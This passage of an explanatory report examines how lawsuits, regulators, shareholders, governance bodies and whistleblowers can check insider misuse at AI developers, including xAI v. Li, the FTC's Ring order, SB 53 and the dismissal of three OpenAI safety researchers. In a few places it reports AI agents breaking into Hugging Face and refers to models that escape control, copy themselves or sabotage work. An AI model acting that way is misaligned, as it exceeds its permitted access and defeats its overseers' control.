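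Intrusion upon seclusion is missing from the table because it carries no fixed sum in damages. A jury might award nothing to one user and hundreds of thousands of dollars to another whom the reviewer was stalking. Such differences also make it hard to bring all 200 claims as a class action, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone.

### Finding out, and getting into court

Most of the 200 users would never sue because they would never learn of the misuse, and a user who did suspect it would need the company's logs to prove it. American courts can order a defendant to hand over its records, but generally only after the plaintiff has filed a complaint with enough facts to make the claim plausible. The user may need the logs to find those facts.

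Time limits add to the difficulty. A claim under the Stored Communications Act expires two years after the plaintiff discovered the violation or had a reasonable opportunity to discover it. California's wiretapping law allows one year. The developer may also have deleted the logs under its normal retention rules by the time a user learns of the reading.

Europeans can ask for some of this information without suing. After a customer and former employee of a Finnish bank learned that staff had looked at his records, the Court of Justice ruled in 2023 that he was entitled to know when and why. The bank did not have to name staff who had acted on its instructions unless he needed the names to enforce his rights, and even then the court would weigh the employees' own rights. A user could ask an AI developer the same questions, but would first have to suspect a reviewer.

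A plaintiff in U.S. federal court also needs standing, which requires a concrete injury. In *TransUnion v. Ramirez* (2021), a credit bureau had wrongly marked 8,185 people as possible matches for names on a government list of terrorists and other criminals, and had sent reports on 1,853 of them to businesses. The Supreme Court held, 5–4, that only those 1,853 had standing to sue over the false reports, because nobody outside the company had seen the error in the other 6,332 files.

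The 200 users are in a better position than the 6,332, because someone did read their chats. A user who can show only that a contractor could have opened his chats would probably lose. The harm must also be comparable to a traditional harm that counts as concrete, and the Supreme Court named intrusion upon seclusion as an example. In August 2025 the Ninth Circuit found no standing in *Popa v. Microsoft*, in which a woman complained that software had recorded her visit to a pet-supply website. Chats about illness or marriage are far more private than that visit. State courts don't have to follow the federal rule, so a plaintiff whose federal case fails for lack of standing may be able to sue again in state court.

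A user's agreement with the developer may prevent him from suing in court. OpenAI's 2025 terms for American consumers required private arbitration of most disputes and barred class actions, although users could opt out within 30 days of opening an account. Anthropic's consumer terms that year required disputes to be brought in courts in San Francisco, and Google's general terms required them to be brought in courts in Santa Clara County. Companies change these terms often, so the version to check is the one in force when the dispute arose.

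Users bound by an arbitration clause can still bring a claim. But arbitration is usually confidential, so the other 199 users may not learn of one user's victory, and few lawyers would take a single claim worth $1,000. People who appear in somebody else's chats never accepted the terms, so the arbitration clause generally wouldn't bind them, but it would be harder for them to show that they had a right to keep the chats private.

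### When the developer sues

A developer that sues its own insider has few of these problems, because it has the logs, wrote the contract, and can usually show a concrete loss. It may also be able to sue a snooping reviewer under the Stored Communications Act, which lets providers as well as users bring claims.

A company whose information was stolen can sue mainly under the federal Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016. It must prove that it had a trade secret and that the defendant improperly acquired, disclosed or used it. A court can order the defendant to stop and to pay for the company's losses, plus any gains the defendant made that aren't already counted in those losses. If the defendant acted willfully and maliciously, the court can add up to twice that amount, along with attorney's fees. But if the company sued in bad faith, it may have to pay the defendant's attorney's fees.

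Contract claims are simpler, because a confidentiality agreement can cover information that isn't valuable enough to be a trade secret. Employees also owe a duty of loyalty while they work for the company. Breach of that duty is probably the best claim against an engineer who secretly slants a system prompt or bets on a launch date, since neither act requires taking a document. An employee who made a secret profit may have to hand it over. The company would struggle to put a figure on its loss from a slanted prompt.

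#### xAI v. Li

The best example involves Xuechen Li, an engineer who joined xAI in February 2024 and accepted a job at OpenAI in the summer of 2025. xAI alleges that he uploaded its entire source code to a personal account before he left. Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Researcher Stole Trade Secrets to Take To OpenAI, Suit Says* (2025) reports xAI's claims that it found the copying in a routine review of logs and that Li confessed in two meetings and a handwritten note in mid-August. He then handed over devices, but xAI says he had already changed the password to an important account.

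xAI's *Complaint* (2025), filed on August 28, combines four claims: breach of contract, theft of trade secrets, violation of section 502, and fraud. Five days later, Judge Lin issued a temporary restraining order. In the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Plaintiffs’ Motion for Temporary Restraining Order* (2025), she gave Li three business days to surrender his devices and accounts for examination, return any papers and list every place where he had kept xAI's information. She also barred him from working on generative AI at OpenAI or any other competitor, or even discussing the subject with their staff, until xAI confirmed that all of the information was gone.

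The order shows how quickly a company with good logs can act. It also gave xAI a good deal of power over Li's career. The ban would end only after xAI confirmed the deletion, though the whole order was due to expire on October 7 unless extended.

The criminal investigation soon slowed the civil case. The FBI had searched Li's home, car and hotel room the day before xAI sued. According to Bloomberg Law's *Accused X.AI Code Thief Faces Civil Order, Criminal Probe* (2025), his lawyer objected that parts of the order could force him to incriminate himself. A list of where he kept the files would have been useful to prosecutors. On September 9, Judge Lin ruled that Li had to answer questions under oath but could refuse individual questions under the Fifth Amendment right against self-incrimination. In a civil case, unlike a criminal one, the court may hold such a refusal against him. She scheduled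 a hearing on a longer ban for December 2, 2025. There seems to be no public report of a final judgment against Li or of criminal charges.

#### The suit against OpenAI

xAI had less success against the company that hired him. It sued OpenAI separately, alleging that eight people had left for OpenAI in quick succession and that at least two, Li and Jimmy Fraiture, had taken confidential material. It pointed out that departing employees had communicated with the same OpenAI recruiter on the encrypted app Signal and had downloaded files while negotiating job offers.

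Judge Lin dismissed the case in February 2026 but let xAI try again. According to *The Black Box Problem in AI Trade Secret Litigation*, an analysis by the law firm Beck Reed Riden, she found that xAI had described what the employees did before they joined OpenAI, but not what OpenAI did. California also rejects "inevitable disclosure", the theory that someone who moves to a similar job is bound to use the old employer's secrets. Its courts fear that it would stop people from changing jobs.

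She dismissed the amended case on June 15, this time without permission to try again. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk’s xAI* (2026) reports that she found xAI had failed to show that OpenAI induced Li to take xAI's secrets. She held that asking a new hire about past work is not the same as encouraging theft, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Again Defeats X.AI Trade Secrets Suit Over Code, Ex-Staff* (2026).

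xAI's early victory over Li had made this claim harder. OpenAI withdrew his job offer, so he never started work there, and xAI could not plausibly argue that OpenAI had used his files or was vicariously liable for him. The trade was probably still worth making, because keeping a secret away from a competitor is better than suing over its use.

If the case had gone further, xAI would have had to prove that OpenAI used the code. Nobody can tell from a chatbot's answers whose training code helped produce it, whereas a competitor that suddenly calls a company's customers has visibly used its customer list. Beck Reed Riden suggests looking for indirect evidence, as in *WeRide v. Kun Huang* (2019), a case about self-driving cars. A new company had demonstrated advanced driving only ten weeks after a former employee left WeRide, and WeRide's expert testified that nobody could have developed the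 technology independently in that time. The judge found this persuasive enough to grant a preliminary injunction. The same argument would be harder to make against OpenAI, which was already building leading models before it offered Li a job.

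## What can regulators and shareholders do about the company and its leaders?

Most access controls and many laws against misuse depend on whether someone in authority permitted the act. They work poorly against the people who give permission, so any check on a company's leaders has to come largely from outside the chain of command.

### Leaders who authorize themselves

Suppose a chief executive tells the head of security to find out what a journalist has been typing into the company's chatbot. The software allows the search because the head of security can grant the necessary access. If the search needs a second approval, the approver also works for the chief executive. The audit log records a search by an authorized employee, and the people who examine the log can lose their jobs for asking about it.

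The company's permission can defeat a case under either the Stored Communications Act or the British data protection offense. Even where the company has a good civil claim, its leaders normally decide whether to bring it.

A chief executive holds his authority for the company's purposes. If he copies the model weights to start a rival business, he is stealing from his employer, even if he signed the access request himself. He also can't excuse the company from its duties to users or regulators by approving the breach. He needs employees to carry out his orders, and they can refuse or tell others, although Forethought's paper on coups warns that AI could replace many of them.

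These limits matter less when the leader also controls the shareholders' votes. Mark Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes at Meta, so a director who tried to restrain him could lose their seat. Charnock and colleagues list the risks of internal deployment as including the concentration of power inside developers and misuse by insiders whom nobody outside can see.

### The case against Ring

The closest American precedent for action against a company over its staff's snooping is a May 2023 lawsuit against Ring, a home security camera company that Amazon bought in 2018. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the main US consumer protection agency, brought the case. Customers used Ring's indoor cameras as baby monitors and put them in bedrooms and bathrooms.

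According to the FTC's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction and Other Relief* (2023), before September 2017 Ring gave every employee, and hundreds of contractors in Ukraine, full access to every customer's videos. An engineer who worked on an outdoor floodlight camera, for example, could watch videos of people in their bedrooms. Until July 2017, employees and contractors could also download the videos and share them without restriction. Ring's handbook prohibited misuse of data, but the company gave no privacy or security training before May 2018.

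Between June and August 2017, a Ring employee watched thousands of recordings of at least 81 women, often for an hour or more a day. He looked for cameras with names such as "Master Bedroom". A colleague noticed and told her supervisor, who replied that it was "normal" for an engineer to view so many accounts. The supervisor did not take the report seriously until seeing that the man watched only "pretty girls". Ring then reviewed part of his activity and dismissed him.

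Ring then required customer service agents to get customers' consent before viewing their videos, but hundreds of other people still had access to everything. In January 2018 another employee used a colleague's email address to find her camera and watched her recordings. The next month, when Ring was trying to look attractive to buyers, it restricted engineers to videos they had a business need to see. Later, an employee gave a customer's ex-husband information about her recordings, and a whistleblower reported that a former employee had handed out Ring devices and secretly watched the people who used them.

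The FTC alleged that Ring detected none of this by technical means and learned of it only because people reported it. Ring lacked basic monitoring until February 2019, so it could not know how many other employees had done the same. The FTC reasonably inferred that further undetected incidents were highly likely.

Ring settled without admitting or denying the allegations. It said they were years old and that it had already fixed the problems itself, according to PYMNTS's *Amazon’s Ring and FTC Settle Charges of Privacy Violations*. Ring paid $5.8 million, and the FTC sent customers 117,044 refunds worth more than $5.6 million, or about $48 each. The $5.8 million settled both the snooping charge and a separate charge that weak passwords and other poor security had let hackers into the accounts of about 55,000 customers.

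The order matters more than the money. Under the FTC's *Stipulated Order for Injunction and Monetary Judgment* (2023), Ring must, for 20 years:

- forbid staff to view private recordings except for listed reasons, such as a legal demand, suspected crime, preventing harm, or the customer's express consent, which accepting general terms of use does not provide
- make reviewers attest that they will watch only for the stated purpose
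- log and monitor each time an employee or contractor opens a recording
- check at least once a year that each person with access still needs it, and hire testers to attack the access controls

An outside assessor, whom the FTC can reject, examines the program after the first year and then every two years. The assessor may not rely primarily on management's statements. Ring's chief executive must certify compliance every year. The company also had to delete any models or algorithms it had developed from its staff's review of recordings collected before March 2018, unless deletion was technically infeasible.

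An order like this deals with self-authorization better than internal rules do, because Ring's leaders can't waive it. But "preventing harm" is a broad reason to watch a video, and Ring must report an incident to the FTC only if it affected at least ten accounts or another law already required notice to a government body. Ring may therefore never have to report an employee who stalks one customer.

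The FTC can bind company leaders personally, though it named no Ring executive as a defendant. In January 2023 it finalized an order against the alcohol delivery company Drizly and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, after a data breach. Even if he leaves Drizly, Rellas has to set up a security program at certain companies he later runs if they collect data on more than 25,000 people.

### Has the FTC acted against an AI developer?

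The FTC does not seem to have brought any case against an AI developer over staff access to users' conversations. But it could use the same legal power it used against Ring, which covers unfair or deceptive practices in almost any industry. A developer that promised strict limits on reading chats but let all its staff read them would be an obvious target.

So far the FTC has mostly asked questions. In 2023 it sent OpenAI a 20-page letter about the company's security and handling of personal data. The FTC's *Order to File a Special Report* (2025) demanded information from companies that offer companion chatbots, including how they collect, store and share what users type. The FTC issued the order for a study and did not accuse any company of wrongdoing.

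On September 30, 2026, the FTC confirmed a broader investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other developers. The Indian Express' *US FTC investigates OpenAI and Anthropic over potential consumer harms* quotes an anonymous source who expected the FTC to look at harm from AI systems that escape their developers' control. The agency also planned to seek testimony from top executives. Keith's *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks* (2026) reports that the FTC had not announced any violation by October 1. CBS News' *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) reports that the agency subpoenaed the two companies in October. Abuse of consumer data can also violate the laws the FTC is enforcing, so snooping by staff could come up in the investigation, but nobody has said that it is a subject.

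In July 2026 the agency also proposed a policy statement under which steering a chatbot's answers toward "undisclosed ideological objectives" could count as deceiving customers. On that theory, it wouldn't matter whether the developer's owner had approved the slant. The theory seems to cover xAI's political edits to Grok's system prompt, which the company made while advertising the chatbot as neutral.

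The proposal's main target, though, is state AI laws. SAN's *FTC takes aim at AI bias* describes it as part of the federal government's campaign against those laws, particularly Colorado's, which the FTC accuses of forcing developers to distort answers. A policy against political bias also gives the government a say in what counts as biased, which raises free-speech problems. The Indian Express notes that the FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, has aligned the agency with President Trump's priorities. The FTC may therefore act against some political slants and ignore others.

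### California and New York: follow your own plan

California's SB 53, in force since January 1, 2026, is the first state law on the safety of the most capable, or "frontier", models. Its strictest rules apply to companies that had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous year and have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. *California SB 53 September 2025* (AGORA, 2025) requires these companies to write, publish and follow a safety framework. The framework must describe how the company manages catastrophic risk from internal use of its models, and how it protects unreleased model weights from unauthorized changes or transfers "by internal or external parties".

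The company chooses what to put in its framework, and Delaney and colleagues point out that neither SB 53 nor New York's similar law sets a minimum standard for it. A developer could probably state that its security doesn't stop sophisticated insiders, as Anthropic does, and still comply. Its leaders can also weaken a control by changing the framework, as long as they publish any material change, with a justification, within 30 days.

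Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, the company must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use. An early version of the bill would have made such assessments public. Legislators made them confidential and cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, according to the California State Assembly's analysis.

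SB 53 defines "catastrophic" risk narrowly. It covers only the risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or causing more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident in which a model helps make a weapon of mass destruction, commits certain crimes without meaningful human oversight, or escapes control. The definition excludes reading users' chats and slanting a model's political answers. It may also exclude a cyberattack in which an insider personally directs the model, because a human is in charge.

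The incident rules have similar gaps. A developer must report a critical safety incident within 15 days, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Stealing or tampering with model weights counts as an incident only if it was unauthorized and resulted in death or bodily injury. If an engineer sold the weights to a foreign government, the developer would not have to report it unless the sale led to harm that the law covers. If the chief executive ordered a secret change to the weights, the company could argue that the change was authorized.

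SB 53 is more useful against leaders who hide bad test results. It prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. A company that redacts a published document must keep the full version for five years, so the two can be compared. Only the state's attorney general can sue for penalties, and the company pays them, not the executive.

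New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) takes effect on January 1, 2027. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it in December 2025 on condition that the legislature would amend it, and on March 27, 2026, she signed the amendments, which brought it close to California's SB 53. The final version requires large developers to adopt, publish and follow a framework (Davis Polk, 2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* gives the maximum penalties as $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, a tenth of the original figures.

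The main difference is that RAISE creates a supervising office in New York's Department of Financial Services. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) describes the office's power to make and enforce rules as broad. The department already regulates banks' cybersecurity, so it knows something about access controls. It might write rules asking for much more detail about insiders, though a court could stop it from going beyond the statute. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) adds that developers will have to disclose who owns them, which at least shows who is in a position to give orders.

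### Europe: duties with larger fines

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act requires the provider of a general-purpose model with "systemic risk", roughly the most capable kind, to ensure adequate cybersecurity for the model and the computers it runs on. "Adequate" is vague, so the EU has a Code of Practice that developers can use to show compliance. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed it in 2025. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta refused to sign.

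Delaney and colleagues quote the Code's duty to "protect against insider threats", which extends to models that try to copy themselves or sabotage work. The Code's listed measures include background checks on anyone who could access unreleased weights, and checks of training data for tampering. A signatory may substitute other measures that achieve the same aim. It must also describe its security measures to the EU's AI Office and report serious incidents within two to 15 days, depending on the type of incident. It must report theft of weights within five days, even if nobody is hurt.

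The Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign it must still comply with the Act in some other way. It is less clear that the Act covers a model that a developer uses only internally, since it doesn't say so explicitly. The duty protects models, so it gives little protection to a user whose chats someone has read.

A user whose chats are misused may have a remedy under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 32 requires a company to keep personal data secure in proportion to the risk, and to ensure that staff handle it only on the company's instructions. Staff who follow an improper order from the chief executive would still meet the second requirement. But the GDPR also prohibits a company from reusing data for a purpose incompatible with the one it was collected for. This rule binds the company itself, so the chief executive's approval is no defense if he has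 staff read chats stored for abuse detection to identify a journalist's source.

Regulators have used these rules in ordinary cases of snooping. In 2019 the Dutch data protection authority fined the Haga hospital €460,000 after dozens of employees looked at a celebrity's medical file without good reason. The hospital did not check its logs often enough and lacked two-step login. A court later reduced the fine to €350,000. In 2020 Hamburg's regulator fined the clothing chain H&M €35.3 million because managers in Nuremberg had kept notes on several hundred employees' illnesses, family problems and religious beliefs. The practice was discovered only because a technical error briefly made the notes visible across the company.

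| Law | What it requires about insiders | Real controls or a plan? | Maximum fine |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | Describe how unreleased weights are protected, and follow the description | A plan | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE, from January 2027 | Much the same, with possible further rules | A plan, unless new rules add controls | $1 million, then $3 million |
| EU AI Act | Adequate cybersecurity for the most capable models | Controls, which the Code spells out | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
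| GDPR | Appropriate security for personal data, and use only for compatible purposes | Controls | €10 million or 2% for poor security; €20 million or 4% for breaking the basic principles; whichever is higher |

For a company with €20 billion in yearly turnover, the maximum fines are €600 million under the AI Act and €400 million or €800 million under the GDPR. California's maximum of $1 million is less than the same company's turnover for half an hour. Actual fines are usually far below the maximum, as in the Haga case, and a regulator must first find out what happened. A $1 million fine is unlikely to deter a chief executive from something he really wants to do, though the publicity might.

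### When must directors pay attention?

Shareholders bear the cost of a fine on the company, even if one executive was to blame. They can try to make the leaders themselves pay through a derivative suit, in which a shareholder sues on the company's behalf and any money recovered goes to the company. OpenAI's and Anthropic's operating companies are Delaware corporations, so Delaware law governs the duties their directors and officers owe them.

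The relevant duty takes its name from *In re Caremark* (1996), a case about a healthcare company whose employees had allegedly paid doctors for referring patients. The judge, William Allen, wrote that directors must try in good faith to set up a system that brings important information to them. In *Stone v. Ritter* (2006), Delaware's supreme court held that a shareholder must prove either that the directors completely failed to set up any system of reporting or controls, or that they had one and consciously ignored the information it produced. Both require bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job and were not merely careless.

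An AI developer's board might be liable on the first ground if it had never asked who could copy the weights or read users' chats. It might be liable on the second if it had received repeated reports of contractors selling access and done nothing. If it had responded to those reports by ordering a fix, it would almost certainly not be liable, even if the fix worked poorly.

Allen called this claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff to win on. Winning has become a little easier since *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019). Blue Bell, a company that made only ice cream, had sold products contaminated with listeria, and three people died. Its board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety. Delaware's supreme court let the suit go ahead because food safety was essential to the company, and the parties later settled for $60 million. A shareholder could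 argue that model security is just as essential to an AI developer, but no court seems to have decided that.

In January 2023, *In re McDonald's* extended the duty to officers, the executives who run the company day to day. Shareholders had sued David Fairhurst, the former head of human resources, for ignoring signs of widespread sexual harassment and for harassing employees himself. Vice Chancellor Travis Laster held that officers must watch for trouble within their own areas and report it upward. By that reasoning, a head of security who knows that staff are reading chats for fun and tells nobody could be personally liable. Laster also held that Fairhurst's own harassment, if proved, was a breach of loyalty to the company. An executive who used the company's logs to pursue a private grudge could similarly be in breach.

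The shareholders still lost. In March, Laster dismissed the claims against the directors, who had responded to the warning signs by firing Fairhurst and improving training. The claim against Fairhurst then failed too, because it belonged to McDonald's, and a board that faced no serious risk of liability could decide for itself whether to sue him.

Many derivative suits fail because the shareholder must first either ask the board to sue or show, with specific facts, that at least half of the directors couldn't judge the matter fairly. The shareholder needs those facts before the court orders the company to hand over evidence. Delaware lets shareholders inspect some company records first. A 2025 amendment limits this mostly to formal documents such as minutes and board presentations, but an improper order is more likely to be in a text message or not written down at all.

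The shareholder also has to show that the company suffered a loss. If staff read a critic's chats and nobody finds out, the company may have lost nothing. The shareholder also gains little directly from suing. Someone who owned 0.1% of a company that recovered $60 million would be better off by about $60,000, before lawyers' fees.

Delaware law doesn't allow leaders to knowingly break the law for profit, so an executive who orders plainly illegal surveillance is disloyal even if the company benefits. This is easier for a shareholder to prove than the failure of a whole monitoring system, because the shareholder only has to show that the executive gave the order and knew it was illegal. However, much misuse of oversight powers isn't clearly illegal. A slanted system prompt, for example, may be a lawful business decision.

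OpenAI and Anthropic are public benefit corporations, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Only shareholders who together own at least 2% of the shares can sue to enforce this duty. If the company is listed, $2 million worth of shares is enough when that is less than 2%. Suits against xAI's leaders would face different rules, because its owner, SpaceX, is a Texas corporation. Since 2025, Texas has allowed many large corporations to require a shareholder to own up to 3% of the stock before bringing a derivative suit.

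### What OpenAI's and Anthropic's special bodies can do

Both companies have added bodies meant to restrain their leaders in ways an ordinary board might not. OpenAI's is the safety and security committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. When OpenAI restructured its business in October 2025, it needed the attorneys general of Delaware and California, who supervise charities, not to object, and it made them a series of commitments in return.

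Under these commitments, the committee oversees safety and security practices in the development and release of models. It can require protective measures and halt a release, even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only the mission, not the shareholders' profits. The foundation alone appoints the company's directors and can remove them.

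The committee can stop a chief executive from releasing a model, but it can't dismiss him. The foundation could bring about his dismissal by replacing directors who refused to dismiss him. A veto over releases also gives less protection against a leader who wants to use a model inside the company, though the committee's power to require protective measures might cover internal use. At the time of the restructuring, every foundation director except the committee's chair, Zico Kolter, also sat on the company's board. Sam Altman, the chief executive, was on both boards. OpenAI promised that within a year at least two of the foundation's directors would not be on the company's board.

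Legal power over a chief executive may also be hard to use. In November 2023 OpenAI's nonprofit board dismissed Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. Almost all the company's employees threatened to leave. He was back within five days, and most of the directors who had voted to dismiss him lost their seats. The attorneys general are harder to remove. They can go to court if OpenAI breaks its commitments or the foundation neglects its charitable purpose, but they would have to learn of the problem first.

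The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust have no financial stake in the company. They hold a special class of shares, which Anthropic designed to let them elect a growing number of directors and eventually a majority. A majority of the board can dismiss the chief executive. The trustees can't give him orders or stop a release themselves, so their influence depends on choosing directors who are willing to act.

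When Anthropic announced the trust in 2023, it disclosed that a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust's powers without the trustees' consent. Anthropic defends this as a safeguard in case an experimental arrangement goes wrong, which is reasonable, but investors and founders acting together could use it to remove the check. Only the company and certain groups of its shareholders can enforce the trust agreement, so an injured user can't.

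Neither body has yet publicly overruled a chief executive over misuse of an oversight power. The trust's decision not to demand an outside review of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report may have been sound, but outsiders can't tell what the trustees knew when they made it. Part-time trustees and committee members learn mainly what management tells them, so if the chief executive is misusing the power, they will probably need an employee to tell them.

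## Are people who report misuse protected?

An audit log records that a reviewer opened a conversation but not why, so a colleague is often the first to notice misuse of permitted access. A colleague's complaint exposed the Ring employee who watched women's videos, although the colleague's supervisor dismissed it at first. When the misuse is an improper order, the person who receives it may be the only witness.

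The public also depends on insiders to learn how companies use these powers. International Business Times Australia's *Inside Project Lily* summarizes an investigation by the news site 404 Media, which used leaked documents to show that OpenAI had hired hundreds of contractors to read excerpts from real ChatGPT conversations and rate possible answers. A filter removes names and addresses before the contractors see the excerpts, but OpenAI acknowledged that the filter can miss identifying details. The contractors also see a summary of the user's past chats, which sometimes includes a location. Improving a model is one of OpenAI's declared purposes, so this isn't misuse, but users learned the details only because somebody leaked the documents.

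A report achieves little if managers ignore it. *OpenAI whistleblowers and ‘a slew of cybersecurity incidents’* (Constantin, 2026) describes a letter in which twenty House Democrats discussed how OpenAI's AI agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July 2026. Citing the New York Times, they wrote that two employees had warned executives months earlier that OpenAI wasn't monitoring its newest models properly in testing. The executives reportedly answered that the tests had to move fast so the models could ship on time.

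### The 2024 "right to warn" letter

AI developers have used contracts to keep people quiet. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) recounts how the researcher Daniel Kokotajlo left OpenAI in 2024 and refused to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company, although he risked losing nearly $2 million in vested equity. OpenAI backed down after press coverage.

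That June, Kokotajlo and 12 other current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". They objected to broad confidentiality agreements and pointed out that ordinary whistleblower laws protect reports of illegal conduct, but many of the risks they feared were not yet illegal. They asked companies to let staff report concerns anonymously to the board, to regulators and to an independent organization with relevant expertise. They also wanted protection for people who went public after those channels failed.

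In the same month, Leopold Aschenbrenner, who had written the memo about OpenAI's weak security, gave his account of his dismissal, which thezvi discusses in *OpenAI #8*. He said OpenAI had dismissed him for sharing a planning document with outside researchers, but he believed the real reason was that he had taken his security concerns to the board. OpenAI denied that those concerns had led to his departure.

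The same pattern makes other cases hard to judge. In January 2026, OpenAI fired a senior safety executive within weeks of her objecting to a product launch and raising child-safety concerns. The company said it fired her for sexually discriminating against a male employee, which she denies. Sayidali and colleagues argue that almost nobody can prove retaliation in such a case. Timing alone is weak evidence because safety staff raise concerns so often that any dismissal is likely to follow one.

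### Using ChatGPT to find leakers

Companies can also discourage reports by monitoring employees for leaks. Stephanie Palazzolo of the news site The Information reported, from a single source, that OpenAI's security staff use a custom version of ChatGPT to find out who has leaked information to the press. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI reportedly uses a "special version" of ChatGPT*, the staff give it the text of a news article, and it searches internal documents and employees' Slack messages and emails. It then lists the files or channels that contained the published information and who had access to them.

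It's unclear whether the tool has caught anyone. ITC.ua's *OpenAI запустила кастомний ChatGPT, який слідкує за листуванням працівників* reports that OpenAI has not commented in detail on its design or scale. According to the article, the tool can reportedly recognize paraphrased information and shorten an investigation from weeks to minutes.

Looking for a leaker is a legitimate use of staff monitoring, and the alleged recordings of OpenAI's meetings show why a company would want to find one. But when a search takes minutes, a company can easily look for the source of a mild embarrassment as well as a serious theft. The same search would also find an employee who warned a regulator, and using it to punish that person would be misuse.

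Access is also poor evidence of guilt. Suppose 300 people could open a leaked document and 30 did so in the week before the story. Even if one of those 30 was certainly the leaker, the average chance that any one of them did it is only about 3%. An investigator will be tempted to start with those who have criticized the company or know people outside it. Critics may be somewhat more likely to leak, but starting with them means that innocent critics face more questioning than innocent colleagues who have not criticized the company.

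OpenAI has itself objected to another company's monitoring. In a November 2026 court filing described in The Straits Times' *OpenAI countersues Apple for stealing trade secrets*, it alleged that Apple continues to access former employees' personal devices and accounts to "monitor and ensnare departing employees". Apple had sued OpenAI over trade secrets in July. An Apple spokesperson quoted in Inquisitr's *OpenAI countersues Apple, says 400 workers left iPhone maker to join it* called the counterclaims an attempt to distract from deliberate theft by OpenAI employees.

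### The dismissal of Korbak, Wang and Balesni

Around October 1, 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, after an investigation into a leak. Korbak and Balesni had led a paper arguing that developers should preserve the ability to read a model's "chain of thought", the reasoning it writes out before it answers. Wang had helped lead OpenAI's work on safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe, and had coined the term "pacing" for slowing AI development so that safety research can catch up.

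The events began with the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI let METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, conduct a limited inquiry, and made Korbak its main technical contact. METR brought in Ryan Greenblatt, then chief scientist of the nonprofit Redwood Research, to help analyze the logs. According to Hindustan Times' *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal article, the scope of the inquiry caused friction inside OpenAI. Mia Glaese, the company's vice president of research and safety, wanted to keep outsiders from seeing its intellectual property, while Korbak worried that METR wouldn't see enough.

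Balesni was meanwhile urging AI companies to agree not to build models whose reasoning people can't read. He said he had shared a proposal with Greenblatt after OpenAI authorized him to discuss it with him, and that he had shared no company secrets. On September 1, The Information reported that OpenAI's new model Astra used a technique that made it more powerful but revealed less of its thinking. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, called the report "confused", and within weeks the company was looking for the leaker.

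Security staff asked the three to unlock their personal phones. Balesni said the investigators named Greenblatt as the suspected leaker and asked to see the researchers' chats with him on the encrypted app Signal. The investigators found that some of the researchers had set their messages to disappear. About a week later, OpenAI dismissed the three in separate meetings held at the same hour. Greenblatt, whom METR has since hired, denies leaking confidential information to The Information.

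#### What OpenAI has said

OpenAI's first statement, on October 1, did not name the researchers. According to The Straits Times' *OpenAI says three employees fired for mishandling ‘sensitive’ info*, the company said three people had "mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures", including in work involving an outside evaluator.

OpenAI's research leaders issued the second statement on October 9, a day after the researchers published a letter. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* prints it in full. The research leaders wrote that a thorough investigation had found violations of "clear policies" and a significant breach of trust beyond what the letter described. They said the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns, and that OpenAI is extremely forgiving of mistakes made in good faith.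 They gave no details, saying the company generally keeps employment matters private.

OpenAI later added that all three had broken its rules more than once and that the problem went beyond their work with an outside evaluator, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), a republished NPR report. A spokeswoman told the Wall Street Journal that OpenAI had not approved the use of Signal, but that this was not the only reason for the dismissals. According to The Hans India's *OpenAI fires three safety researchers over Signal chats*, the company also referred to a "pattern of misconduct".

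#### What the researchers say

Korbak, Wang and Balesni addressed *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* to three bodies that oversee or advise on safety at OpenAI. They denied being the source of The Information's story, which they said had damaged their efforts to limit models that nobody can monitor. They also said they did not believe their dealings with outsiders had gone beyond what their jobs required.

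Korbak says in his defense that the Hugging Face inquiry had no precedent, that OpenAI was writing the rules as it went along, and that he tried to follow them as they stood. *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (The Indian Express, 2026) quotes a post in which he wrote that OpenAI told him orally it was dismissing him for how he had communicated with METR, but didn't say what he had done wrong. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. METR declined to comment on the dismissals.

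Balesni said he had discussed his work with board members and senior executives, kept his managers informed and removed sensitive details before sharing anything. He said publicly that OpenAI had dismissed the three for putting safety ahead of the company's short-term interests (Associated Press, 2026).

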